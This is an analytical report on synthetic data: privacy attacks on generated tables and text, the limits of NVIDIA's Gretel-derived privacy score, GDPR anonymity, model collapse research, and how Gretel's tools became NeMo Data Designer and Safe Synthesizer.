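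Suppose an attack flags 30 of 100 patients who were in the training data as having been in it, and 10 of 100 who weren't. Its true positive rate is 30% and its false positive rate is 10%. It classifies 120 of the 200 patients correctly, or 60%, where guessing would give 50%. If the attacker initially thought there was a 1% chance that a patient was in the data, a flag raises that to about 3%.

An attack can use a stricter or looser threshold for flagging someone as part of the training data, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member of the training data higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

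An attack with a low AUC can still seriously harm a few people. One that flags 10 of the 100 members and no non-members classifies only 55% of people correctly, but it exposes those ten with near certainty. Many studies therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

### Outliers are much easier to find

*Synthetic Data*, by Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), was the first major challenge to the industry's claims. They generated tables of 1,000 rows from Texas hospital records and US census data, using three methods without differential privacy. For each dataset, they tested privacy attacks on five randomly chosen people and five outliers, such as patients with very high bills.

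The random targets were almost perfectly safe, but most of the outliers weren't. In the Texas data, one version of the attack was right more than 60% of the time for four of the five outliers, whichever method had generated the table. With CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, the attack was right more than 99% of the time for one outlier.

The researchers also couldn't predict who would be exposed. That depended on the generator and the statistics the attacker looked at, so a hospital can't simply find its vulnerable patients in advance and remove them.

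Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation. More recently, *ReMIA* (2026) found that synthetic data can offer a better trade-off than older methods that add noise to the real records. Both findings could be right, because the earlier study compared synthetic data with a different method, which groups values and deletes rare rows and is based on NHS England's procedure.

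### Why distance is a poor measure of privacy

Attacks with shadow models take a lot of computation, so vendors and researchers often measure distance instead. For each synthetic row, they find the most similar real row and calculate how far apart the two are. In a common version of the test, a synthetic table passes if its rows are no closer to the training data than held-out real records are.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic data that passes a "distance to closest record" (DCR) check resists privacy attacks. They combined three generators with three datasets and made more than 10,000 synthetic tables, all without differential privacy. Every table passed in seven of the nine combinations, and at most 12% failed in the other two. Yet the attacks still worked on many of the outlier records, with AUCs above 0.8 for some. In the two combinations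 with failures, attacks did about as well on the tables that passed as on all the tables.

People who weren't outliers were also at risk. When the researchers ran the attack on all 1,000 people in one dataset, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

One case shows why the distance test misses so much. Only one person in the census data had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables made with that person in the training data and in none of those made without them, so anyone who saw it in a table could tell that the person was in the training data. The distance test did not detect this leak because the synthetic rows with that value differed from the real person's row in other columns.

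A diagnosis of thymic carcinoma could expose Maria in the same way if she were the hospital's only patient with it. The diagnosis would be weaker evidence if an LLM generated the data, because an LLM can name many diseases that aren't in the hospital's table and might produce this one even without Maria's record.

These attackers had real records from the same source and trained 1,000 shadow models for each target, which few real attackers could do. Distance scores can also overstate the privacy risk. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that if many real patients are alike, a synthetic row will be close to one of them even if the model learned nothing specific about that patient.

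### Attacks on text from LLMs

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) studied a method close to that of NVIDIA's NeMo Safe Synthesizer in *The Canary's Echo*. They used LoRA without differential privacy to fine-tune Mistral-7B on film reviews and news articles. Safe Synthesizer offers a version of the same model. They planted about 500 test texts, known as canaries, in the training data and held back about 500 more. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text then had to work out which canaries had been in the training data.

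The best attack, based on which pairs of words appeared together, had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.74 for the reviews and 0.65 to 0.68 for the news. Most four-word sequences from the canaries never appeared in the model's output, so the model hardly copied anything. The canaries only slightly changed which words tended to follow each other.

These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary patient, because each canary appeared 12 times in the training data. But a patient with many visits might also appear 12 times, with similar notes each time.

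An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model itself did far better, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.999. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) introduced a much stronger attack on synthetic text but still found that keeping the model private gave significant protection. A hospital therefore protects its patients much better if it releases only the synthetic table than if it also shares the adapter.

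### Attacks on tables from LLMs

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on Safe Synthesizer's approach. The attacker needs only the synthetic table and the target's record, not shadow models or similar records. The attack writes each row as a string of characters and counts the single-character changes needed to turn the target's row into the nearest synthetic one.

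This can detect copying that ordinary numerical distance misses. Bills of $48,213 and $98,213 are $50,000 apart but differ by only one digit, which might mean an LLM has memorised the rest.

The table below gives averages over five datasets. To measure usefulness, the researchers trained a classifier on the synthetic data and tested it on real data. An AUC of 0.5 again means guessing.

| Generator | Attack AUC (lower is safer) | Usefulness AUC (higher is better) |
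|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer, based on GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TVAE, not an LLM | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| CTGAN, not an LLM | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| DP-2Stage, based on GPT-2, epsilon of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fine-tuned LLMs leaked a little, and the most useful one leaked the most. RealTabFormer leaked even though its training includes a safeguard based on the distance to the closest real record, so here too distance failed to measure the risk. Mistral looks safer, but its data was much less useful. Ward and colleagues suspect they hadn't found the right settings for the newer models, so a better-trained Mistral might leak more.

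CTGAN's score of 0.49 doesn't mean it's safe. This attack looks for copied digits, which CTGAN doesn't produce, and other attacks in the earlier studies exposed some people in CTGAN's tables.

The attack also worked better when RealTabFormer generated more rows. On one dataset, the attack's AUC rose by up to 0.2 when the synthetic table grew from the size of the original to ten times that size. Long numbers are another risk, particularly for a bank with account numbers and timestamps in its tables.

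Putting real rows into a prompt can be worse for privacy than fine-tuning on them. With 32 to 128 real rows in the prompt, the average attack AUC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was 0.63, and 0.97 in the worst 20 of its 315 runs. The same risk applies to seed data in NeMo Data Designer, so removing personal details from that data may not be enough to protect people.

### What changes with differential privacy?

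Differential privacy limits every membership inference attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ignoring delta, an attack's true positive rate is at most exp(*ε*) times its false positive rate, or about 2.7 times when *ε* is 1.

The limit holds only if the software is correct. Stadler and colleagues tested two existing programs at an epsilon of 0.1, which should have limited the attacker to guessing correctly about 55% of the time. For two of the five Texas outliers, the attacker was right more than 95% of the time. Both programs had read each column's range and list of possible values directly from the private data, without privacy protection, so a patient with a unique diagnosis added that diagnosis to the list.

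When the researchers supplied this information from elsewhere, the guarantee held for most of the outliers. Any tool that forces a model to follow a table's format could have the same flaw if it takes the permitted values from the real table.

The one differentially private LLM in the table above also resisted attack, but its usefulness score was no better than guessing. It may have protected people because it learned almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence that hospitals can have both privacy and useful data.

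*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) tested private evolution, another differentially private method for generating data, and found that practical attacks fell well short of the theoretical worst case. But the gap narrowed on artificial datasets full of random, highly unusual content. An epsilon of 8 may therefore protect a typical patient well in practice but protect Maria less well.

### What NVIDIA's privacy score can show

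Safe Synthesizer's privacy score comes from Gretel. A sample Gretel report combines the same two tests, for membership inference and attribute inference, and NVIDIA's source code for *membership_inference_protection* cites the Gretel researchers' paper.

The membership test is a simple attack that mixes held-out records with an equal number from the training data and flags any record close enough to a synthetic row. According to Steier and colleagues, an attack generally results in the top protection grade if its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged records that really were in the training data) are both below 50%, and the bottom grade if both are 80% or more. The final score averages the results of many such attacks.

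Simulating an attack is more direct than reporting distances, as the Gretel researchers argue. But their simulated attack uses only the distance to the nearest synthetic row, so it would probably have missed the person from the Netherlands. Ward and colleagues found some cases, with real rows in the prompt, where their own attack was perfect and distance-based attacks did no better than guessing.

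The test is probably weak on doctors' notes too. NVIDIA compares free text using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning. When Meeus and colleagues tried an attack based on embeddings, its AUC was 0.51 to 0.59, well below that of the attack based on word pairs.

Averaging makes the score even less informative about rare patients. Suppose the test uses 600 training records and 600 held-out ones, and the attack is always right about 20 unusual patients but guesses on the other 1,180. Its overall accuracy is 50.8%, close to the top grade, even though those 20 patients have no protection.

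Averaging the two tests can also hide a weak result. A table that scores 6 out of 10 for membership and 10 for attributes still gets an 8, which NVIDIA labels "ready for external sharing." A high score isn't enough to justify that label, though a low one is a good reason not to release a table.

### The vendors' reply

Vendors can reply that nobody should rely on the score alone. NVIDIA calls Safe Synthesizer's combination of PII replacement and optional differential privacy "defense in depth". For users who need a higher score, NVIDIA's *Evaluation Report* recommends training the model for less time, adding records or using differential privacy.

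Steier and colleagues list further protections, such as removing duplicate records before training and deleting synthetic rows that are outliers or too similar to a real one. They warn against deleting synthetic rows this way when the customer wants a differential privacy guarantee, because the filter uses the real records.

The reply is partly convincing. Replacing names prevents the most obvious harm, and most people in these studies were fairly safe even without differential privacy. None of the studies tested attacks on Safe Synthesizer itself, so it could leak more or less than the systems they tested.

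Most of the layers are weakest for patients with unusual records. Replacing Maria's name leaves her rare diagnosis in the data, a model is more likely to memorise a record like hers, and the score is an average that barely reflects her individual risk. Only differential privacy is designed to protect every patient. A hospital that accepts the default settings won't get that protection, though NVIDIA can fairly say that it is available.

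### When does the law treat synthetic data as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it don't apply to anonymous information. Synthetic data, like any other data, counts as anonymous only if no one could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved.

In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, European data protection authorities set out three risks to check: that somebody could single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* matches these risks to attacks on generative models. Membership inference is relevant to these risks, but an AUC of 0.6 for such an attack doesn't directly show whether the data is legally anonymous.

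The UK's Information Commissioner's Office suggests imagining a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who searches the internet and public records and asks around, but has no specialist skills. Such a person wouldn't train 1,000 shadow models, but they could easily find the newspaper article about Maria's fundraiser and compare it with a synthetic row that resembles her record.

The fine-tuned model needs its own assessment. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. The attacks on fine-tuned models suggest that a hospital should treat its adapter as personal data unless it has strong evidence that the adapter is anonymous.

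None of this guidance names an epsilon or a privacy score that makes a table anonymous. A hospital or bank would have to make a case based on its own data and the people who will receive it. It should be able to show:

- a legal basis for training the generator, since that step uses personal data even if the output is anonymous
- results of attacks on its most unusual patients or customers, as well as the average
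- what outside information a recipient could combine with the table
- the epsilon, if it used differential privacy, and whether this protects a whole person or only one row
- any contracts or access controls that limit what recipients can do.

The hospital should also repeat the assessment from time to time, because attacks improve and a published table can't be recalled.

### What can a buyer conclude?

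A buyer can conclude from a good score that the table isn't mostly copies of real records and that a simple attack did badly on average. That may be enough for sharing within the hospital, where access controls add protection. Before publishing the table, the buyer should ask for a tougher test. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* favours planting canaries among the real records and checking whether a simulated attacker can tell which ones were included. If the canaries resemble the rarest patients, the result is much more relevant to Maria. Even then, GovTech Singapore's *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* advises considering what a real attacker would know and want before interpreting the result.

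A buyer can use a stated epsilon to work out the most any attacker could learn about whether a person was in the data, provided the software is correct and epsilon covers everything released about that person. An epsilon of 1 per patient is strong protection even without attack tests, but at an epsilon of 8 the canary test is still worth running.

**With neither,** the buyer knows only that a program generated the rows. The safest course is to treat the table as if it were real patient data.

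## Does training on generated data make models better or worse?

Developers of large language models may run out of human writing to train on. In a June 2024 forecast, *Will we run out of data?*, the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, or roughly 240 trillion words. It expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032 if their datasets kept growing as before.

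### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) estimate that the web pages in Google's index contain 510 trillion tokens of text. They start with about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, count about four bytes per token, and allow for the uncertainty in each figure. Only 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to train on, but developers can use that part more than once. If they keep a fifth of all the text and repetition triples its effective size, the usable stock is 306 trillion tokens.

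The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which matches the paper's central forecast of 2028.

The true stock could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI has already pushed back its estimate of when text will run out once. In 2022 it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text does little harm at first. Further discoveries could delay the date again. It could also come sooner, because developers often train small models on extra text to get models that are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that using five times the usual amount would exhaust the stock by 2027.

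New writing won't keep up with the demand for training data. Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

Instead of generating more text, developers can train on the same text up to four times with almost no loss, according to research cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), though the benefit fades quickly after that. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an NVIDIA researcher who works on NeMo Data Designer, puts the practical limit closer to two passes for models that send each token through only part of the network, the design most leading developers now use. Better training methods can also reduce the amount of text needed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimates that its best recipe needs about a fifth as much text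 as the standard one, although its main experiments used only 200 million tokens.

### How model collapse works

Generated text relieves the shortage only if models can learn from it without getting worse. The main worry is model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety as developers repeatedly train new ones on the output of earlier ones.

Random sampling alone can remove rare cases from generated data. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, one of whom has thymic carcinoma. A perfect generator learns every proportion in the hospital's records exactly, then writes 1,000 new rows at random. On average, one of the new patients will have thymic carcinoma, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none do, and the hospital trains its next generator only on the new rows, that generator will have no examples of the disease to learn from and won't be able to reproduce it.

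The disease has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten generations. Even a disease that five patients had at the start would vanish 42% of the time. But if 40% of the original patients smoked, that share would typically drift by only about five percentage points, so someone who checked only the averages might not notice much wrong.

If the hospital carried on for long enough, there is a 40% chance that every patient would end up a smoker and a 60% chance that none would. With 1,000 rows, this would take more than 1,300 generations on average, so losing rare cases is the more practical concern.

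Real generators also introduce errors. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to measurements with two peaks, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. The model may then generate records of patients who couldn't exist, and the next model learns from them as if they were real. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists these two problems and random sampling as the three sources of error that build up over successive generations of models.

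### The 2024 experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, July 2024) brought the problem to wide attention. The researchers took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which was tiny even then, and fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. They had it generate a dataset of the same size by continuing each 64-token passage for another 64 tokens. They then fine-tuned the next model on that output and repeated the process.

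They measured perplexity, which is the number *e* raised to the model's average penalty of −ln *p*. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the real text, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. When they included a random 10% of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. (The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the first fine-tuned model, so its figures may not all come from the same measurement.)

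The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. To test whether repetition was causing the damage, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves, but this doubled the perplexity.

The paper concludes that "indiscriminate use" of generated content causes irreversible defects. The experiment supports this conclusion for a small model that learns its task almost entirely from its predecessor's output. The researchers may also have sped up the damage by generating text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. Their test with 10% real text is more relevant to most developers, and it showed much milder damage.

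### Gretel's reply

The findings were awkward for Gretel, which sold synthetic data. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, shared them on X. He wrote that many researchers saw synthetic data as a philosopher's stone, but that "there is no free lunch", and he argued for combining it with human data. Wang had a commercial interest in this view because Scale AI relied heavily on human workers, while Gretel had a commercial interest in the opposite view.

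Gretel co-founder Alex Watson replied in August 2024 with *Addressing Concerns of Model Collapse from Synthetic Data in AI* (Watson, 2024). He called repeated training on purely synthetic data an "extreme scenario" that didn't represent how developers work. He argued that developers keep their old data, add new human data and check the quality of what they generate. He said they also move to better model designs and use techniques that stop models forgetting what they have learned.

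Watson's points about old data, new data and quality checks are strong, because each gives the next model information that the previous model's output lacks. His point about better designs is weaker, since no design can recover a disease that has disappeared from the training data. He didn't mention the Nature paper's test with 10% real text, which would have helped his case.

The privacy researcher Ana-Maria Cretu took a position between the two. She told Wired that the theory of model collapse was sound, but that most researchers train on a mix of real and synthetic data, and that adding fresh data in every round might avoid the problem. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* also attributes the gap between the Nature result and companies' experience to the experiment's design, which discarded the human data and didn't check the synthetic data.

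### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

Watson's main evidence was *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then had each model write a new set of stories for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test was synthetic.)

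The paper explains the difference with a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns from *T* real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance *σ*². Its expected error is:

*E*₁ = *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, this is 10/100, or 0.1. The first model then produces 111 new answers, with fresh noise, for the second model to learn from.

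If the new answers replace the old ones, the second model inherits the first model's error, *E*₁, and adds an equal amount from the new noise. Each later generation adds the same amount again, so the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*₁. It rises from 0.1 in the first generation to 1.0 in the tenth.

If the new answers join the old ones, they make up only half of the second training set, a third of the third set and a tenth of the tenth. The noise added in generation 10 therefore moves the model only a tenth as far. The error depends on the square of that distance, so generation 10 adds only a hundredth of *E*₁. The total is:

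*E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ≈ 1.55 × *E*₁

The error after ten generations is about 0.155. However long the process continues, the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The paper also covers a developer who discards the real data but generates enough synthetic data each time to match the size of the accumulated dataset. The table gives the error in all three cases as a multiple of *E*₁.

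| Generation | Replace old data | Replace it with a growing synthetic dataset | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Using more synthetic data slows the damage, but only keeping the earlier data, including the real examples, limits how bad it gets. The limit holds even though real examples make up just 10% of the tenth training set.

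The result supports Watson's claim that developers can avoid collapse, but not the stronger claim that synthetic data improves a model, because the error in the linear model never falls below its starting value. A developer in that position would do best to train only once, on the real data.

Later work also makes the ceiling on error look less reassuring. If a developer keeps all the data, the tenth model trains on ten times as much as the first, which the developer may not be able to afford. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each model on a fixed-size sample of it. The error grew faster than when they used all the data, but more slowly than when they replaced the old data.

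Gerstgrasser and colleagues got a weaker result with images of faces. Keeping the old images slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the models gradually lost details such as glasses.

A model that avoids collapse can still be worse than it would have been without synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical result called "strong model collapse", in which making as little as 0.1% of the data synthetic can stop a model improving as its dataset grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found similar lasting harm from mixing real and synthetic data, both in theory and in small language models. Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards reduced the harm, but poor synthetic data was still harmful.

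These results conflict less than they appear to. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, whereas strong model collapse can mean that the error levels off too high.

### What controlled training runs found

The linear model leaves out the main way generated text could help. Its generator can only copy what it learned and add noise, but an LLM can turn a badly written web page into clear prose, or into questions and answers, while keeping most of the facts. Researchers call this rephrasing.

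*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three controlled comparisons below. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared training on ordinary web pages with training on rephrased pages and on "textbooks" that an LLM had written from keywords or outlines.

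With large datasets, training on a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mix with one-third textbooks beat web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds didn't. In a finer search of proportions, the best share of rephrased text was usually about 30%.

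The speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain, because the comparison used unfiltered web pages. Rephrasing would have removed some of the clutter that developers normally filter out. The main results also measure how well the models predict text rather than how useful they are.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues used a tougher comparison. Most of them worked at Hugging Face, which NVIDIA agreed to buy five months later. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Half the tokens were filtered web text, and half were rephrased text from the same source. They averaged the models' scores on 12 tests.

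| Training data | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Filtered web text alone, from the same source | 11.82 |
| Best existing web dataset | 13.77 |
| Half rephrased as summaries | 13.01 |
| Half rephrased in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rephrased as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rephrased as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rephrased as mathematics problems | 15.31 |

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most kinds of rephrasing add little to well-chosen web text, since only a few beat the best web dataset. But nearly all of them beat the text they started from. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because in a related test on larger models, the score rose and fell by more than a point as the size of the generator changed, with no clear pattern.

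Both studies found that a bigger generator isn't necessarily better. Kang and colleagues found no benefit in using a generator with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion was usually enough. Writing a token with a generator of that size takes less than a third of the computing needed to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on it.

The studies differ on whether larger models do better with a larger share of synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. The best share for the larger model may be higher still, because 25% was the most the researchers tried at that size. The two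 studies used different methods to generate text, so there may be no single best ratio.

Tramel, who cites Kang and colleagues' results, calls synthetic data a multiplier on real data and "not a replacement for it (yet)". That is a fair reading of these experiments, but they cover only one round of training and fairly small models, the largest with 6.2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the same trends may not hold above 100 billion parameters or over several rounds of training.

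### Why mathematics and code gain most

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI hype, agreed with Wang's "diagnosis but not his prescription". He thought progress would come from new kinds of AI model rather than better mixtures of data. But he also told Wired in March 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and o3 seemed better at mathematics and coding, where developers can generate and validate large amounts of synthetic data, than at open-ended reasoning.

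Validation lets a model learn from data that is better than its usual output. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time. If it makes ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one is right. When a program can check the answers, the developer can discard the wrong ones and train the next model only on correct solutions. The check adds information that the model could not reliably supply about which attempts were right.

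A poor check loses much of this advantage. Suppose 20% of the programs a model generates are correct. If the developer's tests pass all of these but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 17% of the programs the developer keeps will be wrong. If 20% of a model's essays are good, and an LLM judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, about 57% of the essays it accepts will be bad.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a developer repeats this process. It proves, again for a linear model, that filtering can prevent collapse but eventually pulls the model towards the checker's own estimate. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2.0, the model's estimate is 2.6, and the checker rejects examples too far from its own estimate of 2.1. Retraining on the accepted examples moves the model towards 2.1, which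 makes it much more accurate. But a model that started at 2.05 would also end up near 2.1, and so become less accurate.

The same pattern appeared in experiments. An image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, until its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, its digits degraded badly. Tests with a small language model that summarises news were also consistent with the theory.

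Mathematics and code can be checked unusually well. A program can compare an answer with the known one or verify each step of a formal proof. Tramel gives the example of an LLM translating a Python function into C++, which a developer can run to see whether it works. No equivalent test exists for a moving poem or sensible advice. Even in mathematics the checks aren't perfect, since a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, but they are far less biased than a judge's opinion.

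In 2024 Epoch AI wrote that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields like these. That is no longer quite true, because the later experiments show that rephrased text can also help with general language. Mathematics problems were the best format in Niklaus and colleagues' tests, even though a 1-billion-parameter model wrote them, apparently without any program checking the solutions. Setting out the steps clearly may therefore help even when some answers are wrong. The format also had a direct advantage because mathematics was one of the six skills they tested.

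Generated data still has better prospects in fields where answers can be checked. Rephrasing makes better use of existing text, but it can't add much knowledge beyond what that text and the generator already contain. With a reliable checker, a model can produce correct solutions that nobody has written down, and developers can keep improving it this way as long as it sometimes solves problems it usually gets wrong. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic examples was better for training than the full human-written dataset.

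Much of the data Gretel's customers wanted can be only partly checked. Code can check the fees in a bank chatbot's training answers, but not whether the answers are helpful. If a hospital's generator leaves out patients with a rare disease, checking individual rows can't restore them.

The bank is in little danger of model collapse the first time it fine-tunes a chatbot, because the underlying model has already learned from a vast amount of human text. The danger would come later if it used the chatbot's conversations to generate the next year's training data and threw away its 300 real customer messages. It should keep those messages, add new ones each year and test every new version on real questions left out of the training data.

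## What became of Gretel inside NVIDIA?

The Gretel name dropped out of NVIDIA's product announcements within about six months, but the software survived. NVIDIA turned it into two free tools, NeMo Data Designer and NeMo Safe Synthesizer, and uses the first to make training data for its own Nemotron models. (NeMo is NVIDIA's family of software for building AI models and agents.)

### From Gretel to NeMo

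In April 2025 the founders apparently still expected the Gretel brand to continue. Plushcap's summary of the post by Golshan and colleagues describes what Gretel "will provide" as part of NVIDIA.

Gretel's technology reappeared on 10 June 2025, when NVIDIA released *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), a dataset of fictional Americans. NVIDIA credited "Gretel Data Designer" and said the tool would soon be part of NeMo. By 23 September, when it released a Japanese version of the dataset, NVIDIA called the tool NeMo Data Designer and no longer mentioned Gretel.

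The tool's public code repository dates from 16 October 2025, almost seven months after Wired reported the deal. Greco and colleagues publish the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it if they keep the licence and copyright notices. NVIDIA has released Safe Synthesizer under the same licence, but the release date isn't clear from its undated documentation.

It's unclear when Gretel's hosted service closed or what happened to its paying customers. Neither company seems to have announced a closing date. Numeum, a French trade body for digital companies, describes Gretel in its directory as "now a part of NVIDIA". The entry includes the title of NVIDIA's page on synthetic data, so Gretel's old web address probably leads there.

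*Nvidia Bets Big on Synthetic Data* reported that NVIDIA would add Gretel's technology to its cloud services for developers. NVIDIA does offer Data Designer as a plugin for its NeMo Platform, according to its *Data Designer*, but the plugin is built on the free library. Gretel's customers could sign up on a website, but users of the free tools have to install the software and arrange access to a model or a GPU.

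### Who stayed

Two of the three founders are still at NVIDIA, but they no longer work only on synthetic data. According to NVIDIA, Watson leads product work on synthetic data and on OpenShell, the company's software for AI agents. Golshan also works on OpenShell, and on products involving privacy and data infrastructure. The third founder, John Myers, co-wrote the April 2025 post, but his later role isn't documented.

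The September 2026 paper on Data Designer has 11 authors, at least three of whom came from Gretel: Watson, Maarten Van Segbroeck and Andre Manoel. The lead author, Johnny Greco, probably did too. In slides for a June 2026 talk at Ohio State University, Greco (2026) says he worked as an applied scientist at a startup from 2023 to 2025. Before that he was an astronomer and co-wrote software that generates artificial galaxies.

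People from Gretel therefore still help run the product, though it remains unclear how many of their colleagues stayed.

### How much of Nemotron's data came from the tool?

Around December 2025, Watson wrote on Hacker News that NVIDIA used Data Designer heavily for Nemotron's pre-training and post-training data. NVIDIA's technical reports and the tool's developers document many datasets made with it. But the tool produced only a small part of the synthetic text used in pre-training.

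*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that NVIDIA pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens. The report credits Data Designer with three of the new datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RQA | Graduate-level science questions with worked reasoning | 31.7 billion |
| STEM DQA | Passages from science documents with short questions and answers | 8 billion |
| InfiniByte | Programming problems crossed with ideas from other sciences | 14.9 billion |

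(The InfiniByte figure comes from Greco's slides.) Together they contain about 55 billion tokens.

NVIDIA's new rephrased web text was far larger, at 2.1 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used five different prompts to have an LLM rephrase web pages of medium to high quality. This extended a method it had already used on its best web pages. The report's description of the process doesn't mention Data Designer.

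NVIDIA also used LLMs to write and revise code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on NVIDIA's public datasets, lists sizes for this synthetic code that add up to about 413 billion tokens. It also lists 271 billion tokens for the specialised collection that includes the three datasets in the table. Together with the rephrased web text, these total about 2.8 trillion tokens of new synthetic data, of which Data Designer made about 2%.

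So most of the text that NVIDIA added for this model was synthetic, since the new material totaled somewhat more than 3 trillion tokens. The synthetic share of the full 25 trillion tokens is harder to work out, because that figure includes older data and repeated passes over the same text.

The tool's share may have grown with the next model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes another training run of 25 trillion tokens. According to Greco, science and mathematics data from Data Designer made up 2% of it, or about 500 billion tokens. He puts that dataset at 140 billion tokens, so each token would have been used between three and four times. Greco doesn't explain in the slides why the dataset is more than three times as large as the two science sets in the Nano report.

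In Super's model card, NVIDIA lists 15.6 trillion tokens in 153 datasets and describes their collection only as a hybrid of automated, human and synthetic methods. It doesn't give an overall figure for synthetic data.

Watson's claim is better supported for post-training, where a few thousand examples can teach a specific skill. Greco and colleagues describe datasets for teaching models to write data in valid formats, query databases, search the web and understand long documents.

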